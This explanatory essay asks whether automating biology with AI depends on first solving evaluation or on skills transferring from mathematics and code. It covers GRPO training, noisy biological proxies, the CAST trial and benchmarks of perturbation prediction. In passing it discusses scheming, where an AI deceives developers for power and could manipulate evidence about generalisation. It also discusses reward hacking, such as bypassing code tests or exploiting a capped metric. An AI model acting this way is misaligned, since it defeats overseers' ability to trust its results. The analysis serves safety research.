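# Automating biology with AI: must evaluation be solved first, or can skills transfer from measurable tasks?

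## What is the question, and what does evaluation do in training?

Automating biology means having AI systems do the thinking part of biological research: choosing a question, designing experiments, interpreting the results, and deciding what to try next. AI systems have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can score an answer within seconds. Much of biology has no such quick score, because experiments are slow and the outcome that matters, such as a patient's recovery, may come years later. People who forecast AI progress therefore disagree about how biology would be automated.

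Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system to find a cause of a disease, and the system proposes that a fault in one gene makes a certain type of cell die early. There is no answer key for checking this proposal. Developers who want a system that makes good proposals of this kind can take two routes. In the evaluation route, they try to build ways to judge the proposals, from quicker cell experiments to panels of expert graders, and then train the system on those judgments. In the transfer route, they leave biology's evaluation problem unsolved and train the system on problems that a computer can already score well, mostly mathematics and code, until the skills it gains there carry over to biology.

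*Evaluation* here means any way of telling good work from bad, whether people use it to train a system, measure it or decide whether to trust its output. A *measurable task* is one whose result a computer can score quickly and cheaply, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that comes with tests. In a note that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives conditions for a task that an AI system can practise: the system can start afresh after each attempt, it can make many attempts, and an automatic process can reward each one. The gene proposal fails at least the last two conditions.

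The case for solving evaluation first rests on how well training works once a score exists. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei envisions a world where "anything we can measure will be solved", and expects AI to become much stronger on tasks that can be checked than on those that can't. If he is right, the way to a good AI biologist is to make more of biology checkable. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, after their model became strong at mathematics and code through trial and error against automatic checks. They see great promise in using the same method for any task that a verifier can judge well. For tasks without a good verifier, they call for research into better reward signals and warn that progress may be slow without it.

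Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for transfer in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said Anthropic trains its models on many kinds of task to get skills that generalise, rather than trying to cover every skill. He compared this with early language models: GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, and generalisation came when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad scrape of the internet. He said developers already see "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. He had one small remaining doubt, about work such as making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. That is close to the kind of work at issue here. Amodei's company sells such models, so published experiments are a better guide than his word.

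A developer can follow both routes at once. The routes differ on whether an AI system can become a good biologist while people are still poor at scoring work in biology.

### Three kinds of field

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith describes the transfer route and what worries him about it. The essay is about whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and he uses biology as a comparison. He sorts fields by how people judge the work done in them, and warns that this picture is highly simplified.

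In the fields he calls "number go up", a clear number shows whether the work succeeded. His example is a language model's error in predicting internet text, where lower is better. Much research on making AI more capable has such numbers.

Carlsmith classes biology as normal science, along with physics, neuroscience and mathematics. Biologists who judge a colleague's work ask whether the experiment was useful, what the result means, whether that reading fits the other data and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier than a score, but Carlsmith thinks scientists have a fairly strong record of answering them, with clear progress and a lot of agreement among experts. He credits this record to experiments, which keep correcting ideas against data, and to formal methods such as proof. He finds fields harder to judge where these are scarce. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited experimental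 access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

In conceptual research people can rely on neither, and have to think and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he rates the human record there as pretty weak. Research counts as conceptual because of how it has to be judged, whatever talent it takes. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

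Biology's place in the middle affects the choice of route. Biologists can tell good work from bad, which gives the evaluation route something to build on, but they do it slowly and by judgement, so developers can't simply use their evaluations as a training signal. The boundaries are also loose, because one field can contain both kinds of task. Carlsmith grants that checking whether a piece of mathematics is correct could count as "number go up". Deciding which theorem deserves ten years of work, however, takes taste.

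He raises transfer as a limit on his own optimistic argument. He argues that companies have strong reasons to automate sciences like biology, so they will put a lot of effort into evaluating fuzzy research, and the methods they find could also help alignment research. But developers might instead automate the fields they cannot judge well by training AI on crisp metrics until it gains general abilities that transfer to those fields.

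He worries that this path might require significantly more powerful and general systems, and so bring a greater risk of *scheming*, in which an AI system deliberately deceives its developers to gain or keep power. He also worries about timing. During an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do AI research and so sharply speed up their own improvement, companies might spend most of their effort automating AI research, because that makes most sense for them, and put little into biology. Whatever they eventually learned about evaluating biology could then come too late to help alignment research.

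The danger warning applies specifically to the transfer route, and only if transfer takes stronger systems than the evaluation route would and stronger systems are more prone to scheme. Bad timing could spoil either route, since timing depends on where companies put their effort. Carlsmith presents both problems as possibilities. In a footnote, he also describes the view that any hard enough target would do for training a general intelligence, so developers could pick any metric and push it up. He expects this view to miss many crucial aspects of how AI development works in practice.

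### Training, measuring and checking

"Solving evaluation" could mean several things, because people use evaluation for three jobs that make different demands.

An evaluation used as a training signal has to score every attempt the system makes. Guo and colleagues' main run had 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. That comes to more than five million scored attempts, so the scoring had to be fast and nearly free.

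Measuring progress is far easier. Developers need to know whether today's version is better than last month's, and a modest set of questions with known answers is enough for that. DeepSeek measured the same run on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Carlsmith points out that such a measure helps even if nobody trains on it, because developers can try changes and keep the ones that work.

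Checking a finished result means determining whether it is correct when nobody knew the answer beforehand. Guo and colleagues imagine future systems that use biological or chemical reagents to validate their final results. In the disease example, this validation is the laboratory work that shows whether the faulty gene kills the cells.

A science can have one of these without the others. DeepSeek's team could measure their model on software engineering, but the tests took so long to run that they did little large-scale training on such tasks. Researchers could measure a model's progress by testing it on disease genes discovered after its training data ends, but the results would not show whether its next proposal is true. A clinical trial can settle whether a drug works, but it is far too slow to score millions of attempts.

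So with the transfer route, developers don't need training scores from biology, but they still have to find out whether the skills carried over, and somebody still has to establish that the gene matters before anyone designs a drug around it. Carlsmith suggests studying how the system generalises as a partial substitute for direct checking. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a system on level one, test it on level two, and treat the result as evidence about level three. He adds that this fails with a scheming system, which could manipulate the evidence.

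"Solved" is also a matter of degree. An evaluation may cover only a tenth of a field's work, be right nine times in ten, or cost too much to use often. Where no automatic check exists, people use a *rubric* or a *proxy*. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an open-ended answer. A proxy is a quick measurement used in place of the outcome people care about, such as a cell assay in place of a patient's recovery. A proxy's *predictive validity* is how closely its ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the real outcome.

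### How a model learns from a verifier

A language model gets its basic knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model tries tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. A *verifier* is a program or model that scores answers during this phase. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training where a verification function supplies the reward. Previously, developers used a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer.

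The verifiers used to train DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were simple. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, for example inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases.

One round of training on one problem goes like this:

1. The model answers the same problem eight times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
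2. The verifier gives 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one. Say that two pass and six fail.
3. The training program computes the mean reward, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, which measures how far the attempts disagree.
4. Each attempt gets a weight, equal to its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73 and a failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58.
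5. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with positive weights become more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely.

This is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek used. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the weights from the share p of attempts that pass: √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure. A rare success therefore gets more weight, about +2.65 for a single pass in eight attempts compared with +1 for each pass when half the attempts pass. The weight applies to the whole attempt, including every reasoning step, so when a verifier checks only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same weight as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

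If all eight attempts fail, the mean is zero, every reward equals the mean, and every weight is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs commonly add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The weights are also zero if all eight pass, so in both cases the model learns nothing from the verifier. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the model may still change slightly, because the training objective typically includes a separate term that keeps it close to a reference version.

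Such wasted rounds are common. If a model solves a problem with probability p, eight attempts will all succeed or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is about 10% for a problem it solves a quarter of the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of the problems gave no signal with eight attempts each, and 17% gave none with 64. The model had always or never solved about 11% of the problems, and if that held, these would give no signal at any number of attempts.

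In the disease example, training would have nothing to reinforce if the model never proposed a true cause, because even a perfect and instant verifier would score every attempt zero. Developers would need either easier versions of the problem or a model that already succeeds occasionally. Pretraining and practice in other fields are ways to get such a model, so the evaluation route may also depend on some transfer.

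A verifier can also reward the wrong thing. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the task. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that bypasses the tests on its code. Unlike scheming, reward hacking doesn't require the system to seek power. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that an automatic check guarantees only that scoring is repeatable and takes few resources. It rates the gap between the check and the goal as low for exact answers in mathematics and medium for search questions, where partial credit for overlap with the right answer can reward the wrong passage.

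Guo and colleagues found that reward models, which are trained to judge answers, are easier to exploit than fixed rules. They left reward models out of training on reasoning tasks because they had seen long training runs end in reward hacking. They did use them for helpfulness and other general qualities, which no fixed rule could judge, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that more could lead to hacking. A developer who trains a model to propose causes of disease, with another model as the judge, should expect the same problem.

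## What makes research in biology hard to evaluate?

A developer who distrusts reward models could test the AI's answers with laboratory experiments instead. In the disease example, technicians can introduce the faulty gene into a dish of cells and count how many survive. An experiment is much harder to game than a reward model. But experiments are slow, their results vary, and results in a dish of cells may not hold in patients.

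### Slow experiments

The 10,400 steps of DeepSeek's main training run had to run in sequence because the model learns from each batch of attempts before it makes the next. If a laboratory could test a whole batch at once and report back in three days, the same run would take about 85 years. A developer might manage with far fewer steps, but even 100 would take ten months.

Much of biology produces results slowly. In *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, Moskowitz describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus to cure ageing. The model suggested an automated farm for killifish, small fish with short lives, on the grounds that researchers have plenty of treatments to try but no fast and reliable way to find out whether they work. Even the shortest-lived killifish live for a few months, so a laboratory would get perhaps two or three rounds of results a year. A treatment that works in fish may also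 do nothing for people.

Laboratories have had more success at running many experiments in parallel. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single experiment can now measure tens of thousands of gene knockdowns, in which researchers turn down one gene's activity and watch how the cell changes. That still covers little of what biologists might want to know. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and the same pair may behave differently in another type of cell, so someone has to choose which experiments are worth running.

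### Noisy results

Repeating an experiment often gives a different result. Turbine, a company that builds computer models of cells, examined whether cultured cells survive a drug, which it considers probably the least noisy measurement in the field. Turbine's *So how do you benchmark biology?* explains that a model can predict a randomly removed fifth of the results in a standard dataset with about 90% accuracy. Most of this accuracy comes from general tendencies, since some drugs are strong against almost everything and some cell lines are frail whatever the drug. Researchers instead want to know when a drug works unusually well on a particular kind of cell. After Turbine corrected for the general tendencies, repeat tests of the same drug correlated at only 0.51.

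Turbine takes 0.51 as the best score a model could reach, which is a little too strict. If the errors in two repeats are independent, a model that predicted the true response perfectly would correlate with a single test at √0.51, or about 0.71. Even so, one test is a poor verifier, since it would often reward the worse of two proposals. Averaging repeated tests helps, but by the standard formula for combining repeated measurements (Spearman–Brown), a laboratory would have to run every test nine times to get averages that correlate with each other at 0.9.

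### Several defensible methods and no answer key

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives three reasons why biology is hard to test with benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare models. It illustrates them with metformin, a common diabetes drug that helps only some patients.

Scientists can study the same biological question in many valid ways. To learn why a drug works in only some patients, one scientist might compare the genomes of patients who respond with those of patients who don't. Another might compare their gut bacteria, since bacteria can break down some of the drug. Both approaches are reasonable, so a grader can't mark down an AI system for choosing either one.

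Anthropic's second reason is that researchers make many subjective decisions, and in noisy data small differences in those decisions can reverse the conclusion. In 2011 a team reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond to metformin. The result held up in two groups of patients and had a plausible mechanism. A year later another team tested the variant in people at risk of diabetes and found no effect. Then a third team pooled five groups of patients and found an effect, though a smaller one than in 2011. An AI system that had proposed this variant would have received full, partial or no credit depending on which paper its developers used as the answer key. The studies enrolled different people, so this is not purely a case of analysts disagreeing about the same data. The variant may matter more in some groups than in others, and a developer who wants an answer key also has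 to settle whether it does.

Graders can avoid judging the choice of method by checking only the final conclusion, as in BixBench, a benchmark built on biological datasets. Anthropic objects that BixBench's reference conclusions come from individual scientists, whose own choices may have shaped them.

Third, nobody knows the answers to many of the most valuable questions. Doctors have prescribed metformin for decades, but researchers are still unsure which molecule in the body is its main target. Developers would most like to test their models on questions like these. Anthropic has an interest in how people test its products, but other researchers could check all three points, and none of the points makes its models look good.

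### Wrong ideas that prove useful

Even if a grader could find out quickly and for certain whether a hypothesis was true, that wouldn't show how valuable the hypothesis was.

In the 1990s the biochemist Katalin Karikó wanted to prevent clots in heart bypass grafts using messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. The RNA she added to cells provoked strong inflammation. Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman noticed that another kind of RNA, which contains chemically modified building blocks, provoked much less. When they put a modified block into messenger RNA, the inflammation fell. They published this result in 2005, and fifteen years later Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna relied on it in their COVID-19 vaccines. The plan for bypass grafts never became a standard treatment, so a grader who scored it on whether it prevented clots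 would have given it no credit.

Moskowitz tells a similar story about a project with no medical aim. In the 1960s, Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze wanted to know whether anything could live in extreme heat, and found a bacterium in the hot springs of Yellowstone. More than a decade later, other researchers needed an enzyme that could survive the repeated heating in PCR, a method for copying DNA, and took one from that bacterium.

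These are famous successes, and people don't collect stories about failed ideas that led nowhere, so a developer can't just reward failure or curiosity. Expert judges might recognise a promising failure early, but most of the people who judged Karikó's work in the 1990s didn't.

### Outcomes that appear only in patients

In the 1980s, the frequency of extra heartbeats looked to cardiologists like a good proxy for survival after a heart attack. Patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. It seemed clear that damaged heart tissue was producing stray electrical signals, and that one of these might set off a lethal rhythm. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well.

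The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. The investigators first gave each patient a drug openly. Only those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed, and for whom it had therefore worked on the proxy measure, went on to the trial itself, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

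NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on one of the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 but kept testing a third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it too because of excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild or symptomless arrhythmias after a heart attack doesn't improve survival and can increase deaths.

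The drugs did what the proxy measured, and nobody had exploited a flaw in the test, so this wasn't reward hacking. Moskowitz observes that a perfect optimiser could have ranked both drugs as spectacular candidates, and that better optimisation would not have fixed the mismatch between the proxy and the real outcome. He still defends proxies, because they let researchers try thousands of ideas cheaply before testing a few on the real outcome. In CAST, that final test took 22 months and almost 1,500 patients for two drugs.

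### How good does a proxy have to be?

Most proxies are neither perfect nor as misleading as the one in CAST. A simple model shows how much their quality matters. Give every candidate drug a proxy score and a true value, and measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

true value = r × proxy score + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the proxy. A researcher tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The noise played no part in the choice, so for the winner it still averages zero. The winner's expected true value is therefore r times the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution. That maximum is about 2.51 for 100 draws, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million.

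| Correlation r | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.89 |

A researcher with a good proxy (r = 0.8) and 100 candidates can expect a slightly better drug than one with a middling proxy (r = 0.5) and 10,000 candidates. The second researcher would need about 20,000 candidates to catch up. Searching a million candidates with a poor proxy (r = 0.2) gives a worse expected result than searching 100 with the middling one. If r is negative, a larger search makes the expected result worse.

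Real results may be worse than those in the table, because the model assumes that the proxy and the outcome are as strongly correlated among extreme candidates as among ordinary ones. An AI system trained hard against a proxy will search for extreme candidates, including unusual ones for which the proxy doesn't predict the outcome.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, worked out a fuller version for drug discovery. They asked what share of the candidates that pass a test would succeed. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often improves that share more than testing ten times as many candidates. Testing more candidates does little if the correlation is very low, and several weak tests don't easily make up for one strong one. In one example, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds,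 while three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 screen 70. Scannell and Bosley also assumed normal distributions in their main analysis. Other distributions they tried often gave similar results, but not always.

Scannell and Bosley built their theoretical model to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists could make and test far more compounds. They suggest that a good disease model leads to a good drug, after which researchers move on, and the diseases left over are those with poor models. This is a hypothesis, and a theoretical model can't show that this process caused the rise in costs. If the hypothesis is right, though, AI developers will find the worst proxies in the diseases where new treatments are most needed.

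The search for antibacterial drugs offers some evidence that the choice of test can matter more than the number of compounds tested. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, compares two periods. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. Around 2000, companies tested about ten million against isolated bacterial targets and found less. Later searchers may also have faced a harder task because the easy drugs were already on the market, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the change in testing method.

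Researchers can rarely measure a proxy's predictive validity directly, because they would have to test a representative sample of candidates in people, including those that failed earlier tests and so never reach a clinical trial. Scannell and colleagues add that researchers would need hundreds of candidates to confidently distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7, even though the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters human trials.

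So a faster test does little for the evaluation route unless it also predicts the outcome. If an automated laboratory scored a million proposals, but its scores correlated with outcomes at only r = 0.2, it would produce a lot of training data, and an AI trained on that data would be a weak biologist. *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, from Decoding Bio, reports the blunter view that feeding AI data from poor biological models just gives more wrong answers per second.

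### Protein structure has a crisp test

Most of these problems don't arise in some parts of biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and predicting the shape from the sequence is a measurable task. Entrants in CASP, a long-running competition, predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. A program can then compare each prediction with the measured structure. According to Moskowitz, this common target helped organise the progress that led to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction system.

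The experiments behind this test were slow and expensive too, but laboratories had already done them. Each measured structure goes into a public database, where developers can use it to score any number of predictions. Scannell and Bosley estimate that the working hours crystallographers needed per structure also fell by a factor of a thousand or more over 50 years. And laboratories can agree on what shape a sequence takes, at least for most well-folded proteins.

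Developers got that clarity by keeping the task narrow. AlphaFold's original task left out much of how a protein moves, what it binds to and what it does in a living cell. Anthropic makes the same complaint about CASP and ProteinGym, which compares predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory measurements. Both have solid answer keys but cover only a small part of what biologists do. An accurate structure also doesn't show whether a protein is worth targeting with a drug, which depends on what happens in patients.

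### Predicting how a cell responds

To study how a cell responds to a change in one gene, researchers turn the gene up or down, which they call a perturbation, and measure how much RNA the cell then makes from each of its other genes. The measurements are public and plentiful, and a computer can quickly compare them with a model's predictions. Yet researchers disagree about whether the most elaborate models predict these responses better than trivial ones do.

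*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. Five were foundation models, which learn from large general datasets before developers adapt them to a task.

In the first test, the models had to predict what happens when two genes are turned up together. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. They were compared with a simple baseline that added the two single-gene effects. For example, if gene A raises the output of a third gene by 1 unit and gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts that the pair will raise it by 1.5. All seven models had substantially larger errors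 than this baseline.

Biologists care most about pairs of genes whose combined effect is surprising, meaning that it can't be predicted by adding their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 surprising effects among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4%. None of the models was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change.

The second test used single genes whose perturbations were not in the models' training data. None of the models that could attempt it consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a method that predicts the average response in the training data for every gene. A linear model first trained on perturbations in a different cell line performed best. The team asked the models' developers to check its code, but the comparison covered only four datasets, all from cell lines of a kind that some developers exclude from training because they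 carry so many mutations. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models.

An average can do so well because many perturbations stress a cell in similar ways. A method that has learned only this shared reaction gets much of the answer right without any information about the specific gene. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues found that simple averages performed about as well as established models across ten datasets. They proposed scoring each prediction on how well it captures the effects that distinguish its gene from the others.

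Later in 2025, Miller and colleagues replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, arguing that the scoring was at fault. They tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets, using a positive control that should score well and negative controls that should score badly. A metric that hardly separates the two can't distinguish a good model from a useless one, and common choices such as mean squared error often failed this check. On the metrics that passed, such as those that give more weight to the genes that respond, deep-learning models beat the average and the linear baselines, and in some cases even the sum of single effects.

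Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) discussed this argument in a workshop talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, and listed a weakness for every metric they considered. For example, if graders look only at the genes that change most, they have no negative examples, so a model is not penalized for predicting changes that never happen. Two groups of experts have therefore studied the same kind of predictions with defensible methods and reached opposite conclusions.

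Work from 2026 suggests that there is something to learn beyond the average, but that models have learned little of it. Huang and colleagues checked whether predictions got the direction of change right for the 100 genes that responded most strongly. In one cell line, a fairly simple statistical method using a pretrained model's description of each protein beat the average by 2.31 percentage points. There was no gain in K562, and the result in a third dataset was too uncertain to show whether the method did better. They also showed that randomly shuffling a prediction's values among the genes leaves its score on two common metrics exactly the same, so a model could do well on those metrics while being wrong about every gene.

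*The Delta Gap* (2026) again reports that a trivial linear method outperformed several deep-learning variants. It also tests a method that finds the most similar perturbations in the training data and averages their responses. This method scored 0.211 when the similar perturbations were chosen by GEARS, one of the seven models in the *Nature Methods* study, and 0.592 when they were chosen using the true responses. A real system wouldn't have the true responses, so 0.592 is a ceiling, but it suggests that the data contain a good deal of information that the models miss.

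A public contest run by the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, ran into the same trouble. The institute had already announced a model called State, which it claimed was the first to consistently beat simple linear baselines. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* counts more than 1,200 teams that submitted results. One of them was Turbine, whose *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) recounts how a method first described in 1970 led the table for a while and finished 15th. The blogger gmdbioinformatics, in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, traces part of the problem to a measure that averaged the error over 18,000 genes. Many of those genes are barely active, so noise outweighed the signal and very few entries beat the baseline. The organisers capped the penalty for a poor score, but a team that has reached the cap can make its predictions even worse on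 that measure without losing anything, which creates an opening for reward hacking. The Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* lists metric design among the things that still need work.

Even if researchers agree on a metric, it will still be a proxy. The models predict RNA levels largely because laboratories can measure RNA cheaply and in bulk. In their talk, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze suggested other targets, such as how fast cells multiply, how strongly they contract and whether immune cells become exhausted. These are closer to what goes wrong in a patient, but most of them don't yet have datasets as large as those for RNA.

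## Does training on mathematics and code improve performance in other fields?

The transfer route would let developers train a model without choosing a metric for cell responses or waiting for laboratory results. It works only if training on mathematics and code also improves a model at work it wasn't trained on. Since 2025, several groups have tested this on small open models, which anyone can download and train further. They trained a model on one kind of problem and tested it on others. Models that improved at mathematics often improved at code too, and sometimes at science questions. Results in medicine were weak or negative, and every test was far shorter than a research project.

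### Why skills might carry over, and why they might not

Solving a hard mathematics problem and looking for the cause of a disease both require planning an approach, noticing when it is failing and checking the result. If training strengthens these habits, a model should be able to use them on any subject it knows about. Programming overlaps with biology more directly, since much of modern biology consists of analysing large datasets with code.

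Carlsmith describes, but doubts, a stronger version of this idea, in which intelligence is a general ability that any hard enough optimisation will develop. Language models provide some evidence for it, because a model trained only to predict the next word also learns translation, arithmetic and some programming. But that model learns from text on almost every subject, which is much broader training than competition mathematics.

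There are also reasons to think that skills don't transfer far from the tasks a model practised. A contest problem contains all the information needed to solve it, and the solver knows that an answer exists. Habits that work under those conditions may do harm in biology, where the evidence is incomplete and a neat explanation is often wrong. A model may also lack the necessary facts, since practising algebra won't teach it which cells use a particular gene. And reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may only bring out abilities the model gained in pretraining, without adding new ones.

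### Changing the problems and the reward separately

Developers usually train on mathematics with a verifier and on conversation with a reward model. If the two kinds of training transfer differently, either the problems or the reward could be responsible. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied each separately. They started mainly from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. Each run used 5,000 prompts drawn from competition mathematics, web questions mostly about science and engineering, open-ended chat requests, or a mixture of these. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that never saw the correct answers.

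The scores in the table are percentages. MATH500 is a mathematics test, HumanEval is a programming test, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval 2 uses chat requests and measures how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's answer over a standard answer.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
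| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on chat requests improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The model trained on mathematics scored slightly higher on the hardest problems, with 14.3% on recent AIME contests compared with 11.7% for the model trained on chat. Training on mathematics with a verifier improved chat performance considerably, but left it far below the level reached with the reward model. More data of the same kind didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

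This result seems encouraging about transfer, since skills moved between quite different tasks, but less so about what the model learned. If 5,000 chat requests with no answer key can replace 5,000 mathematics problems, most of the improvement in mathematics probably didn't come from learning more mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may itself partly detect whether an answer is correct. They also found that a thousand chat requests were enough for most of the gain, which suggests that the training brought out abilities the model already had.

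Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in a usable form. On MATH500, Yin and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the original model's responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, so better reasoning explains most of the improvement there. Formatting may explain more of the gain in coding. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 32.9% to 87.2% on HumanEval after training on mathematics, but the 4B model started at 58.5%, and the 8B model is unlikely to have been so much worse at programming.

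The science scores, which matter most for biology, changed little. Training on mathematics with a verifier left the 4B model at 43.4% on GPQA and raised the 8B model from 40.9% to 43.4%. Even training on web questions, many of them scientific, lowered the 4B model's score when a verifier supplied the reward. These differences are hard to interpret because the version of GPQA used has 198 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Only about a tenth of the questions are in biology.

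In this experiment, doing well on "open-ended" tasks also means giving good replies to chat requests. A judge can prefer a clear and friendly explanation of a disease without knowing whether it proposes the right cause. The gap between the verifier and the reward model therefore suggests that a verifier misses qualities people value in open-ended answers, but it does not show whether scientific judgement is one of them.

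### Science and medicine after training on mathematics

A larger model gave a more hopeful result. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains into other fields. Because the models differed in size, data and training method, the team then ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions, here from the larger Qwen3-32B.

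RLVR raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.0% to 55.7%. Its score also rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA, far more than chance would explain, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish exams for health professions, it rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%. Training the model to copy solutions worked almost as well for mathematics (52.0% on the AIME) but lowered its scores elsewhere, to 34.8% on HeadQA and 21.9% on LiveCodeBench. Its score for following instructions dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%.

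The likely reason is that RLVR changes the model less, because it trains the model on its own attempts. Huan and colleagues checked how highly the original model had ranked the words that each trained model chose. The average shift after RLVR was about one place in the ranking, compared with 10.6 places for one of the models that had copied solutions.

Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain in other fields by the average relative gain in mathematics. The 79.6% they report for the RLVR model on other kinds of reasoning is misleading, because a very low starting score makes a relative gain very large. The model's score on one planning test, ACPBench, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, which accounts for about 87% of the summed gains outside mathematics. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so random guessing should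 beat 10.7%. The original model probably failed to give answers in a form the grader could read.

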